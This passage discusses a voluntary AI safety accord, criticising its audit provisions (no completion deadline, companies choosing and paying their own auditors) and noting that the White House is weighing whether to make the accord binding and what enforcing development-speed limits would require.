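Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but that reveals little about the audit. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but her question is fair. An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, and there is no agreed standard for these audits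 that would expose leniency.

The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force would make the promises harder to drop, but it would not by itself limit how fast companies develop AI. To enforce such a limit, auditors would need access to unreleased models and a figure to check, such as the computing power each company uses for research. Either could first appear in the timetables due on 31 December.
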